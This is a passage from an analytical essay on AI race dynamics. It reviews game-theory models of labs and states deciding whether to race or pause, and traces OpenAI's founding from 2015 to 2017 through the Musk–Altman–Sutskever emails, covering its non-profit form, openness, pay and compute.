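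Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. The 2013 paper treats losing to a hated rival as equally bad as disaster, but Roussel and colleagues allow catastrophe to be much worse than losing. If the harm from catastrophe is large enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is small, both race, especially when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of harm, both may prefer a pause but need to trust each other, or a cautious leader may pause while the state behind it keeps racing.

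That last case is close to what the founders of AI labs fear. It arises when the state that is behind hopes to overtake more than it worries about losing control, so the leader's good example does not help. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a mutual pause are limited now but improving as concern about AI grows. Two of the seven belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it.

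### What makes companies willing to hold back

If holding back benefits a company only when others do it too, the company needs to know how much it must trust them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gives a general rule. In the paper, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of safety, and it can still compete on everything else.

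Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates. A company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it cuts corners while the other cooperates, and d if both cut corners. It should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

In Grace's game with a 50% chance of destruction, a side should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will. Both sides could want to hold back and still keep building because each is only 70% sure that the other will hold back.

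Companies can make cooperation more likely by earning more trust or by changing any of the four payoffs. Cooperation is easier when companies gain more from cooperating together, lose less from cooperating alone, gain less from cheating, or suffer more when everyone cuts corners. Enmity makes cooperation harder because it makes it worse to lose to a company that cheated.

Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies don't lower their safety standards to get products out sooner. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe products. These pressures set a minimum standard that competition cannot easily lower. Their argument also gives reasons to doubt that such pressures would be enough for AGI. Customers have trouble judging how safe an AI system is, much of the harm may fall on other people, and no company could pay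 for a large enough catastrophe. A sudden leap in AI could also give one company an overwhelming lead before courts or regulators could respond.

They are more hopeful about a race with no finish line, in which companies must keep working to stay ahead. Companies still have an incentive to hurry, but because they interact repeatedly, they can reward restraint and punish cheating.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine this possibility with a model of two firms that adjust their speed as they go. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress at a rate α and fall with its rival's progress at a smaller rate β.

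If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the effective rate of disaster from racing is lower than this, racing is worth the risk and the firms cannot sustain a slower pace. When the rate is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would do better to slow down for a while, even against a rival that never slows down. Between the two limits, the firms can settle into either racing or pacing. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

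In this model, profit-seeking firms can restrain each other without a government, but only if they believe the danger is large compared with the money to be made. They care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms would slow down more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can develop a model internally for a long time before its rival finds out can build a large lead. In the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if the rival finds out soon enough. The 2013 result that ignorance is safest does not carry over to this game, since firms that can respond to each other need to see what the other is doing.

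Distrust can keep firms racing even when they would rather stop. In January 2026 Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms in this position, each of which suspects that the other might never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster, even if neither is actually that reckless. Founders who describe a rival as impossible to restrain are expressing this suspicion, which can keep the race going even if they are wrong about the rival.

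When trust is moderate, a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first. Improving transparency can therefore make an early stop harder to achieve before further improvements make it easier.

### Close rivals and rivals who fall behind

In the 2013 model with public information, a closer race is always more dangerous because the leader has less room for precautions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found that the effect of a close race depends on how hostile the competitors are. They study states that can deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they know how to make it safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state won't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a very hostile state that is only slightly behind may cut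 corners to get ahead, and in that case the risk falls if it draws level.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports results that fit the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. Human players chose between safe and unsafe development as the race went on. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The game was simplified, so the experiment is better evidence about how people react to losing than about what an AI company would do with billions of dollars at stake.

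This matters for a founder who hopes to restrain the leading lab by catching up with it. A new lab usually starts behind. If it is very hostile to the leader and close enough to have a chance of winning, it may be the lab most tempted to skimp on safety, whatever its founders intended.

Better safety techniques would help such a lab less than expected, because a competitor can use them to go faster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call this risk compensation, and find that it can sometimes cancel or even reverse the benefit. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that avoids some of these problems. The leading state shares other technical discoveries, and in return the state behind gives up the dangerous technology. Both may keep to the deal without outside enforcement, depending partly on how far ahead the leader is.

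Later work also qualifies the finding that knowing a rival's capability is dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) note that two states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety if they learn they are close. They find that public information is safer than private information unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, so even the smallest lead is decisive.

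The result about enmity has held up better when the assumptions are changed. More hostile competitors still take greater risks in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller.

### Whether more labs still mean more risk

For founders, the most important result is the effect of adding another lab to the race, and several economists returned to it in 2026. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

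Each lab hurries more when there are more labs, for two reasons. It is responsible for a smaller share of the total danger, so it pays less attention to the danger its own speed adds. It also has more rivals to win the prize from. In Gan's main example, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

The 75% figure is an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Gan then adjusted the strength of competition so that three labs would race at the scenario's speed. The other figures show how the model's results change with the number of labs, and are not forecasts. If three labs followed a common speed limit that maximised their joint payoff, the risk would fall to 6%, but they would take 69 months instead of 18 to complete the same stage of development. A lab that slowed down alone would achieve much less.

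Gan's model also shows risk compensation. If safety research became 25% more productive and the three labs kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would speed up in response, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

Publishing everything could have the same effect as the common speed limit. If every lab released its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have a reason to consider the whole danger. This is a formal argument for the kind of openness a non-profit lab might offer, but it works only if all the labs take part. Real labs publish late and keep some research private, and Gan leaves out foreign competitors, who could also use the published findings.

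Extra labs also do harm under a different assumption about resources. Gan gives each new lab its own compute, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed amount of resources among the firms. In this model, when the industry is split into more firms, they spend a larger share of those resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. If the market is large enough, the firms race even though each expects that achieving AGI will do it more harm than good.

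But more competition doesn't necessarily lead to earlier deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms rush when being first brings a large advantage, but may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's mistakes. A lab that expects finishing first to give it permanent control of the future has little reason to wait for those lessons.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that entry by a cautious public developer can still improve the outcome in some circumstances, as can mergers and binding commitments. A new private lab could have the same effect only if it remained cautious while competing for the money and compute needed to keep up.

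## 2015 to 2016: OpenAI is founded as a non-profit rival to Google

On 24 June 2015, a month after first asking Musk about a rival to Google, Altman emailed him a plan for one. In the email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces, he proposed to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". He thought the safest future was one in which many people held the power of AI. The lab would start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View, California.

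Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide, and he suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The person running the lab would probably not be one of the five. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), which lists the emails revealed at the trial of Musk's lawsuit.

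Keeping the head of the lab off this board would have given the five members some protection against an over-eager researcher. But the five would have chosen themselves and answered to no one else. Altman wanted to prevent a few people at Google from controlling AGI, yet his first draft gave that control to a few people he knew. The group never formed, and OpenAI began with Altman and Musk as co-chairs.

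### Choosing a form, a name and a number

In October, according to The Verge, Altman suggested that Musk commit $100 million and asked for a further $30 million over five years. He also proposed a safety board, starting with the two of them, as the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. Musk answered that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that later went in the wrong direction.

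By 20 November the plan was a Delaware non-profit called YC AI. Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, would sit on its board. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Musk disliked the arrangement because he wanted the lab to be independent of Y Combinator, and thought that paying people a non-profit salary plus Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". He wrote that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary company that pays corporate tax.

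In another email that month, after a call with Greg Brockman, Musk instead proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a charity under the US tax code. It would aim to eventually earn more than it spent, but would keep any surplus in its reserves. Both sides in the lawsuit could therefore find support in Musk's emails from that month. PBS reported that OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in court about his preference for a standard company. Musk testified that he could have started a for-profit "and I chose not to", according to Quartz (2026). Judging by the emails, Musk may not have settled on a legal form and may have cared more about other things.

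One of those things was DeepMind. Musk's first idea for OpenAI's name was "Freemind", to suggest AI that anyone could use, in contrast to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

Brockman, who was drafting the public announcement, wanted a different tone. He hoped the lab would enter the field "as a neutral group" that collaborated widely and got people talking about humanity winning instead of any one company. He also thought this was the lab's best way to become a leading research institution. Musk approved the draft but said that $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending" and that they should announce a $1 billion funding commitment instead. "This is real," he added, promising to cover whatever other donors did not.

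So Musk based the funding figure on what rivals spent, and nobody in the published emails worked out what the research would cost. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise a tenth as much, according to OpenAI's statement about the lawsuit (OpenAI, 2024).

Altman and Musk exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs on 8 December, the day OpenAI filed its articles of incorporation. Musk reminded Altman that the whole point was "to attract top talent". On 11 December, hours before the announcement went out, Altman wrote that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI to try to kill it. He had heard that DeepMind staff were cornering people at NIPS, the field's main conference, and asked Musk's permission to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. An hour later he reported that the team felt great, since DeepMind did not have "'do the right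 thing' on their side".

The only evidence in these emails of what DeepMind intended comes from Altman, who was asking for money when he wrote. Even so, OpenAI had changed the market for researchers before it published anything.

That evening Musk told the founding team that rivals outmanned and outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin". His worry had grown by February 2016, when he emailed Brockman and Altman about how much to pay new hires. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote in the email, which Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes. He wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given "their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

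### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because Larry Page had called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Page made the "speciesist" remark when Musk called that answer insane. Musk said he had looked for the opposite of Google, "an open-source nonprofit", according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

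This is Musk's account, and he gave it in a lawsuit in which a noble founding story helped him. It has some independent support from the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue at a party and described the argument in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In Tegmark's version, Page called Musk speciesist and defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Tegmark had his own tie to Musk, who had given $10 million to Tegmark's Future of Life Institute in January 2015.

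The dates are a bigger problem for Musk's story. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the argument in 2013, but *The New York Times* puts it at Musk's 44th birthday party in the summer of 2015. Musk turned 44 on 28 June, four days after he agreed to Altman's plan. The two friends may well have had the same argument many times. But Musk was already trying to keep DeepMind away from Page during the sale to Google, so the insult can't have started his distrust of Page. It also doesn't explain why Altman, who sent the first email, wanted a rival.

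At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt offered a simpler explanation, that Musk ultimately cared about winning the AI race with Google, not about non-profit status. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports both explanations. They differ less than the lawyers' arguments required, because someone who thinks a Google victory would be a catastrophe will care intensely about beating Google and treat the legal form as a means to that end.

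### The counterweight argument, claim by claim

Put together from the emails, the founders' case for a competing lab has six premises:

1. Someone will build AGI whether or not the founders do.
2. Without a new lab, Google will probably build it first.
3. AGI in Google's hands would be more dangerous than AGI in the new lab's hands.
4. The new lab has a real chance of winning.
5. The new lab will still be the safer one by the time it wins.
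6. The competition will do less harm than the new lab prevents.

Altman and Musk hardly tested whether anyone could stop or slow AGI. They had planned a public letter on regulation, but in June Altman wanted to hold it back until the lab was running. Musk testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to explain his fears, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), but a single meeting doesn't show that governments would never act. The argument can survive some doubt on this point. But if nobody would have built AGI without a second lab pushing, OpenAI created a danger rather than preventing one.

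Google really was ahead. Musk told the jury that it had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance". In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, years before many experts had expected a program to do so. It was less clear how close Google was to AGI. In February 2016, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He mentioned learning without labelled examples, applying old lessons to new tasks, and language, at which "we're also doing pretty badly".

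Musk's own figures implied that DeepMind would probably not build AGI in those years, and it did not. He defended his estimate by saying it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That makes sense for a manager who is already competing, because complacency could lose the company its market. But it is a poor rule for deciding whether to start a race over something dangerous, because if each side overestimates the other's progress, both will hurry more than the facts justify.

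Musk thought Google was more dangerous mostly because of the character of Page and Hassabis. He believed that Page did not care whether humans survived and that Hassabis wanted one mind to rule the world. Yet Hassabis had negotiated limits on Google and invited Musk to join the oversight board, and Shane Legg had been warning about unsafe AGI for longer than anyone at OpenAI. A better objection, which did not depend on anyone's character, was that Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin held most of the votes in Google, so two people could decide what to do with AGI if the contract with DeepMind failed. That objection also applies to any plan that would leave the decision to five friends or two co-chairs.

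The founders were more optimistic about the new lab's chances than their description of Google would suggest. After telling his team how badly they were outgunned, Musk added, "I like the odds." A belief about how research works made this optimism reasonable. In February 2016, Sutskever held that powerful ideas come from top people, while massive clusters of computers "play a less important role" (OpenAI, 2024). If he was right, a lab could catch Google by hiring a few dozen of the best researchers, which a charity could afford. But a charity would need far more money than anyone had promised if compute mattered more.

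OpenAI became a serious competitor, so those who thought it had no chance were wrong. But it did so after raising billions from investors, whereas the lab its founders compared with Google in 2015 was a charity. Anyone who cites this later success to defend the founding argument also has to show that the company kept the charity's safety advantage.

The founders thought about that danger but planned only internal checks, and nobody in the emails proposed an outside body that could stop a release. The safety board, the bylaw on dangerous technology and the clause in researchers' contracts would all have depended on OpenAI's own directors and staff. If competition put the organisation under pressure, they would feel it too.

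Competing with Google also risked harm by accelerating AI development. In 2016 Musk urged his colleagues to "imbue the company with a high sense of urgency" and to produce something significant within six to nine months, so that talented researchers would take notice. In the interview *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he told *The Economist* that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had then spun out of it, and that these actions had accelerated AI, "which wasn't really my intention". Musk has his own reasons to criticise OpenAI, but here he is also criticising his own decision. The Star's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, likewise suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without the rivalry between those two companies.

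A defender of OpenAI can answer that other rivals would have appeared anyway. Facebook already had a large AI lab, and the ideas behind deep learning were public. On that view, OpenAI sped up the race by a few years at most, though this would still matter to anyone who thinks safety research needs more time.

### The break-even condition

The last four premises combine into one inequality. Let H_rival be the probability of catastrophe if the rival builds AGI first, and H_self the probability if the new lab does. Let p be the chance the new lab wins, and r the extra risk from racing.

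If nobody founds the lab, the risk is H_rival. If somebody does, it is

(1 − p)H_rival + pH_self + r.

Founding the lab reduces the risk only if

p(H_rival − H_self) > r.

Suppose the new lab has a 10% chance of winning, and the risk is 30% if Google wins and 10% if the new lab does. Ignoring the effects of racing, the founders reduce the overall risk from 30% to 28%. If racing adds more than two percentage points of risk, the world would have been safer without the new lab, even though that lab is safer than Google.

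The numbers in the table are invented to show how the result changes.

| Chance that the new lab wins | Risk if the rival wins | Risk if the new lab wins | Room for added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 2 points |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 10 points |
| 10% | 30% | 25% | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 30% | 35% | None: founding the lab adds 2.5 points |

The two-point benefit is small. If the rival responds to the competition by testing less, its own risk only has to rise from 30% to a little over 32% to cancel it. The 2013 race model gives reasons to expect this response when teams are hostile and closely matched.

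Founders can't easily improve one term without making another worse. A lab raises its chance of winning by moving faster and taking more money. If it skimps on testing to move faster, H_self rises, and the rival has to hurry too. The founders also have to estimate H_self themselves, and people tend to overestimate how careful they will be. The third row shows what happens if they are somewhat less careful than they hoped.

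The inequality also compares founding a lab only with doing nothing, but the founders had other options. Musk could have given more money to safety research, as he had that January, or taken the seat on DeepMind's board and tried to influence the company. The researchers who cared about safety could have worked on it inside Google. Any of these options might have achieved little, but the founders needed to show that their plan was better, and the emails don't compare them.

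The condition shows how much the case for founding OpenAI depends on a judgement about Google, which Musk drew largely from private conversations. Someone who thought Page would let humanity die out might put H_rival at 90%, and a few points of added risk would then be worth accepting, so the condition doesn't show that founding OpenAI was a mistake.

### Why the founders wanted a charity

The non-profit form was supposed to make the new lab safer than its rival, or in terms of the inequality, to keep H_self low. The simplest reason was that a charity has no investors. The founders' announcement said OpenAI had no obligation "to generate financial returns". A charity's directors could therefore hold back a profitable system they had doubts about, which a company's directors might feel bound to release.

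Trust was another reason for them to choose a non-profit. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), Henry Hansmann explained non-profits as a response to what he called contract failure. Buyers can usually compare products, agree on a price, check what they received and complain if it falls short. When they can't, a for-profit seller has the opportunity and the incentive to deliver less than it promised. The non-distribution constraint weakens that incentive, so customers may prefer a non-profit even if it is less efficient.

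In one of Hansmann's examples, famine relief, the donor pays for food that someone else eats. In another, a listener who gives to a public radio station can't tell whether the gift paid for any extra programmes. In a third, a family paying for a nursing home relies on a frail relative to judge the care. AGI research for humanity's benefit has features of all three. Its donors are not the main beneficiaries, no single gift has a visible effect, and outsiders lack the expertise to judge the work.

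Hansmann acknowledged that non-profits have trouble raising capital and that their managers have less reason to control costs. He also thought that regulators often did a poor job of enforcing the ban on distributing profits. The ban removes only the motive of taking money out. It does not remove the desire for power, for fame or for beating DeepMind, all of which OpenAI's founders feared in other people and sometimes in one another. A sincere charity can also lack the competence to control the system it builds.

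The founders also promised to share the benefits widely, which a charity can do without taking anything from shareholders. If rivals had believed this promise, it would also have reduced their enmity. It was hard to believe from a lab whose co-chair wrote to colleagues about getting "whipped by Deepmind", but those emails were private, and Brockman's neutral tone prevailed in public.

### How open OpenAI meant to be

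Sharing the benefits could mean giving everyone the technology itself. OpenAI wrote in its founding statement, quoted by the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Altman and Musk told interviewers that the best defence against the misuse of AI was for as many people as possible to have it. Brockman also told *Wired* the following spring that if many AI agents had similar capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

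Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex*, published a long objection called "Should AI Be Open?". He imagined one researcher who wants to build AI safely and will spend years on it if necessary, and another who doesn't care about safety and will run the most powerful system available. If the careful researcher is ahead and works in private, there is time to solve the safety problem, but if they publish everything, the other can run the same design immediately. Alexander argued that openness therefore lets the most careless person set the pace of AI development.

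Alexander's conclusion depended on how quickly AI would improve and how hard it would be to control, both of which were uncertain. If AI improved slowly and people could control it easily, the main danger was that one company would monopolise it, and OpenAI's strategy made sense. If an AI could go from below human level to far above it within days, many AIs would have no time to balance one another. If controlling it was also hard, spreading the design would be reckless. He thought the founders had adopted a strategy suited to people who didn't fear superintelligence, even though they had said publicly that they did.

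On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court documents emailed Musk a link to the post. The sender congratulated him on landing a SpaceX rocket, then warned that open-sourcing AI would not "somehow magically solve the safety problem" and that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger to the world. The sender asked Musk for his counter-arguments.

Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied. He agreed that if AI's abilities leapt suddenly, openness would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. As the lab got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open." He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed, answering "Yup."

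OpenAI's March 2024 statement quoted this exchange as proof that Musk had never expected OpenAI to give AGI away, and *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reported it the same way. The email is good evidence for that claim, and it contradicts Musk's later account of an open-source charity that became closed without his knowledge. But the quotation in the body of OpenAI's statement ends just before Sutskever's next clause, in which he added that sharing everything was definitely right in the short term, and possibly in the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

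In that clause, openness is a way to recruit people and will eventually end, which the recruits did not know. The founders did not entirely hide this possibility. Altman told Musk in June 2015 that they would keep discussing what to publish, and in March 2016 Brockman planned to tell *Wired* that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. But a reader of the December announcement would have expected the lab to publish by default, and would not have guessed that its chief scientist expected it to stop.

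Sutskever's plan answers only part of Alexander's objection. A lab that stops publishing cannot take back what it has already published, and the methods that make AI dangerous may look harmless years earlier. The lab also has to recognise when to stop while it is trying to stay ahead. Nick Bostrom raised a related concern in a paper on openness that he circulated in 2016. He thought that publishing research was mostly good in the short term, but that it could later help those behind catch up, making the race closer and encouraging everyone to take more risks.

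Openness was supposed to prevent the concentration of power that OpenAI's founders feared at Google. If OpenAI kept its most powerful systems to itself, it would hold that same power. How that power was used would then depend on who controlled OpenAI, so the safeguards in its legal form mattered more after Sutskever's reply than they had at launch.

### What the mission was worth in pay

Openness helped recruit researchers because many of them wanted to publish. The founders also hoped people would accept less money to work for a charity. They planned to admit in their announcement that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", and Musk hoped that the goal and the structure would matter more "to the best in the field".

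An email Brockman sent in February 2016 gives figures for the lower pay they accepted. OpenAI first offered each member of the founding team a salary of $175,000. The day after the launch, it raised this to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counter-offers. They also received 0.25% of Y Combinator's stock, which Brockman estimated was worth about $260,000 after allowing for an eight-year wait to sell. New recruits received $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000, which they could take as stock.

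Brockman then listed what the competition was paying:

| Researcher | Offer or pay elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million a year, a verbal offer from Facebook |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google |
| John Schulman | $250,000 a year from DeepMind, which he thought he could raise to $300,000 |

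Zaremba's salary at OpenAI was 22% of Facebook's verbal offer, or about 43% if all his Y Combinator stock counts as pay for one year. A standard offer of $300,000 would have cut Tulloch's income by more than 60%. Brockman wrote that Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about such a large pay cut, and Tulloch stayed at Facebook. Schulman took no pay cut, since his OpenAI salary was higher than DeepMind's opening offer. DeepMind may have made bigger offers in December, but the only DeepMind figure on Brockman's list is far from massive.

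Musk told Brockman to offer higher pay. "We need to do what it takes to get the top talent," he wrote. In 2018 *The New York Times* reported, citing OpenAI's tax filing, that OpenAI had paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. Sutskever said he had turned down offers several times larger than the one he accepted. OpenAI paid Goodfellow, who joined in March, more than $800,000 that year. He earned more in those ten months than in a year at Google, where he returned in 2017.

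Some of the founding team therefore accepted much lower pay for the sake of the mission, while the few stars whom rivals wanted most gave up little or nothing. Charities may pay only reasonable salaries, but almost any salary looked reasonable next to the offers from Google and Facebook. A charity that competes with the world's richest companies for the same fifty people ends up with similar costs.

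### A billion dollars, mostly unpaid

OpenAI paid those salaries from much less than the $1 billion its founders had announced. According to its 2024 statement, the non-profit had raised a total of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. That is roughly $135 million, or about 14% of the announced sum. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave $30 million in 2017.

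The shortfall did not quite break a promise, since the announcement had warned that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the commitment in the next few years, and Musk left in 2018. But OpenAI could not plan around either Musk's offer to cover the rest or the other donors' pledges. Even small pledges could go unpaid. Brockman told one potential donor, Marissa Mayer of Yahoo, that he was personally giving $100,000, and he admitted at the trial that he never did, according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

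Estimates of Musk's own contribution vary widely. In 2023 he said he had given about $100 million. TechCrunch then searched the tax filings and could trace only about $15 million to him, according to Business2Community. CCStartup breaks this down into $10 million that the Musk Foundation sent in 2016 through another charity connected to Altman, probably another $5 million in 2017, and nearly $250,000 worth of Tesla cars. The figure at the trial was $38 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

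The lower figures are consistent with each other. In 2016 OpenAI was still waiting for its tax exemption, so money went through another charity, and wealthy donors can give in ways that keep their names out of public filings. TechCrunch's $15 million is therefore a minimum. The $38 million fits OpenAI's "less than $45 million", but neither it nor TechCrunch's figure supports the claim of $100 million.

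The need for compute soon tested the founders' independence from large companies. In April 2016 Musk asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to sell OpenAI one of his first AI supercomputers. Musk described OpenAI as a non-profit developing safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions", and Huang agreed. In September Microsoft offered OpenAI computing time with a list price of $60 million for $10 million over three years. The $50 million discount was more than Musk ever gave OpenAI in total. In return, Microsoft wanted OpenAI to promote its cloud service, and Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous. He accepted after Microsoft dropped the demand for promotion and let either side leave at any time.

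Within a year of its launch, OpenAI, a charity meant to counterbalance Google, was relying on Microsoft for cheap computers. The terms gave Microsoft no ownership or control, and a university might have made a similar deal. But the deal shows how a lab without shareholders could still come to depend on a company with its own interests.

In December 2016, Musk told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he doubted OpenAI would catch DeepMind on its current course. He wrote that choosing the non-profit form, which he had helped to do, "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because people at OpenAI felt less urgency. A year earlier, OpenAI's freedom from commercial pressure had been the reason for trusting it with AGI more than Google.

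## 2017 to 2019: the cost of compute and the end of the pure non-profit

Within a few months of Musk's complaint about urgency, his colleagues had a more practical reason to doubt the non-profit structure. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had once considered talented people far more important than large computing clusters, but by the summer of 2017 he thought that no amount of talent could build AGI without far more computing power than OpenAI had.

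### Why Sutskever changed his mind

In a progress report to Musk on 12 June 2017, Sutskever wrote that a lab needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before just to compete. A lab can use a large cluster to run many experiments at once, or to run one big experiment quickly. Sutskever thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, but until recently a bigger cluster had not helped anyone do that. Google could run more experiments than a university, but not much larger ones, so a university could keep up. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI systems, in a single experiment, so labs with larger clusters could now run big experiments faster.

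A month later Sutskever sent Musk and Greg Brockman a longer argument titled "The business of building AGI". He thought neural networks, an old idea, had failed for decades mainly because computers were too slow. Breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers lose track of the details of longer experiments and cannot improve them quickly, and when an experiment takes less time, they just use a bigger model. The computing that a lab can do in about ten days therefore limits what it can discover. He compared this to physics, where cleverness cannot make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

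He still thought the field lacked several key ideas, such as how to make a system curious or able to apply what it learned about one thing to another. But he expected people to find those ideas once they had the hardware to test them. He then estimated what hardware each lab had.

| Lab | GPUs, by Sutskever's estimate |
|---|---|
| Google Brain, Google's other AI research team | About 100,000 |
| Facebook's AI lab | 15,000 to 20,000 |
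| DeepMind | 50 per researcher for exploratory work, and 5,000 rented from Google Brain for AlphaGo |
| OpenAI | 600 |

Sutskever had some basis for these figures, having worked at Google Brain until late 2015. He was also making a case for more money. He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. After that, spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially. He thought OpenAI could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

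A charity could just about afford the 5,000 GPUs, which would have taken roughly half of what OpenAI raised that year. The case for a new legal form rested on the $10 billion, which was a forecast. Some of Sutskever's other forecasts in the same email were far too optimistic, such as that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. But he was right that compute would become the main constraint, and $10 billion now looks low. In 2026 Safe Superintelligence, the lab he founded after leaving OpenAI, reportedly received $5 billion from Nvidia in one deal.

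This meant that OpenAI had to compete for computing power as well as researchers. Its mission had persuaded some researchers to accept lower pay, but being a non-profit did little to reduce the price of computing, apart from occasional discounts. The big companies' labs had an advantage because many belonged to cloud-computing businesses and did not pay market rates for server time (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*).

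Sutskever also proposed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. He thought this would put OpenAI far ahead of everyone. An exclusive deal for the best hardware would have concentrated the power of AI at OpenAI, although the founders said in public that it should be widely distributed.

### China as a reason to change course

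On 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever's email, Musk told Brockman that a non-profit had been right early on but might not be right any more. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. In December 2024, OpenAI published Brockman's message about the conversation, along with other emails it had chosen for its defence against Musk's lawsuit.

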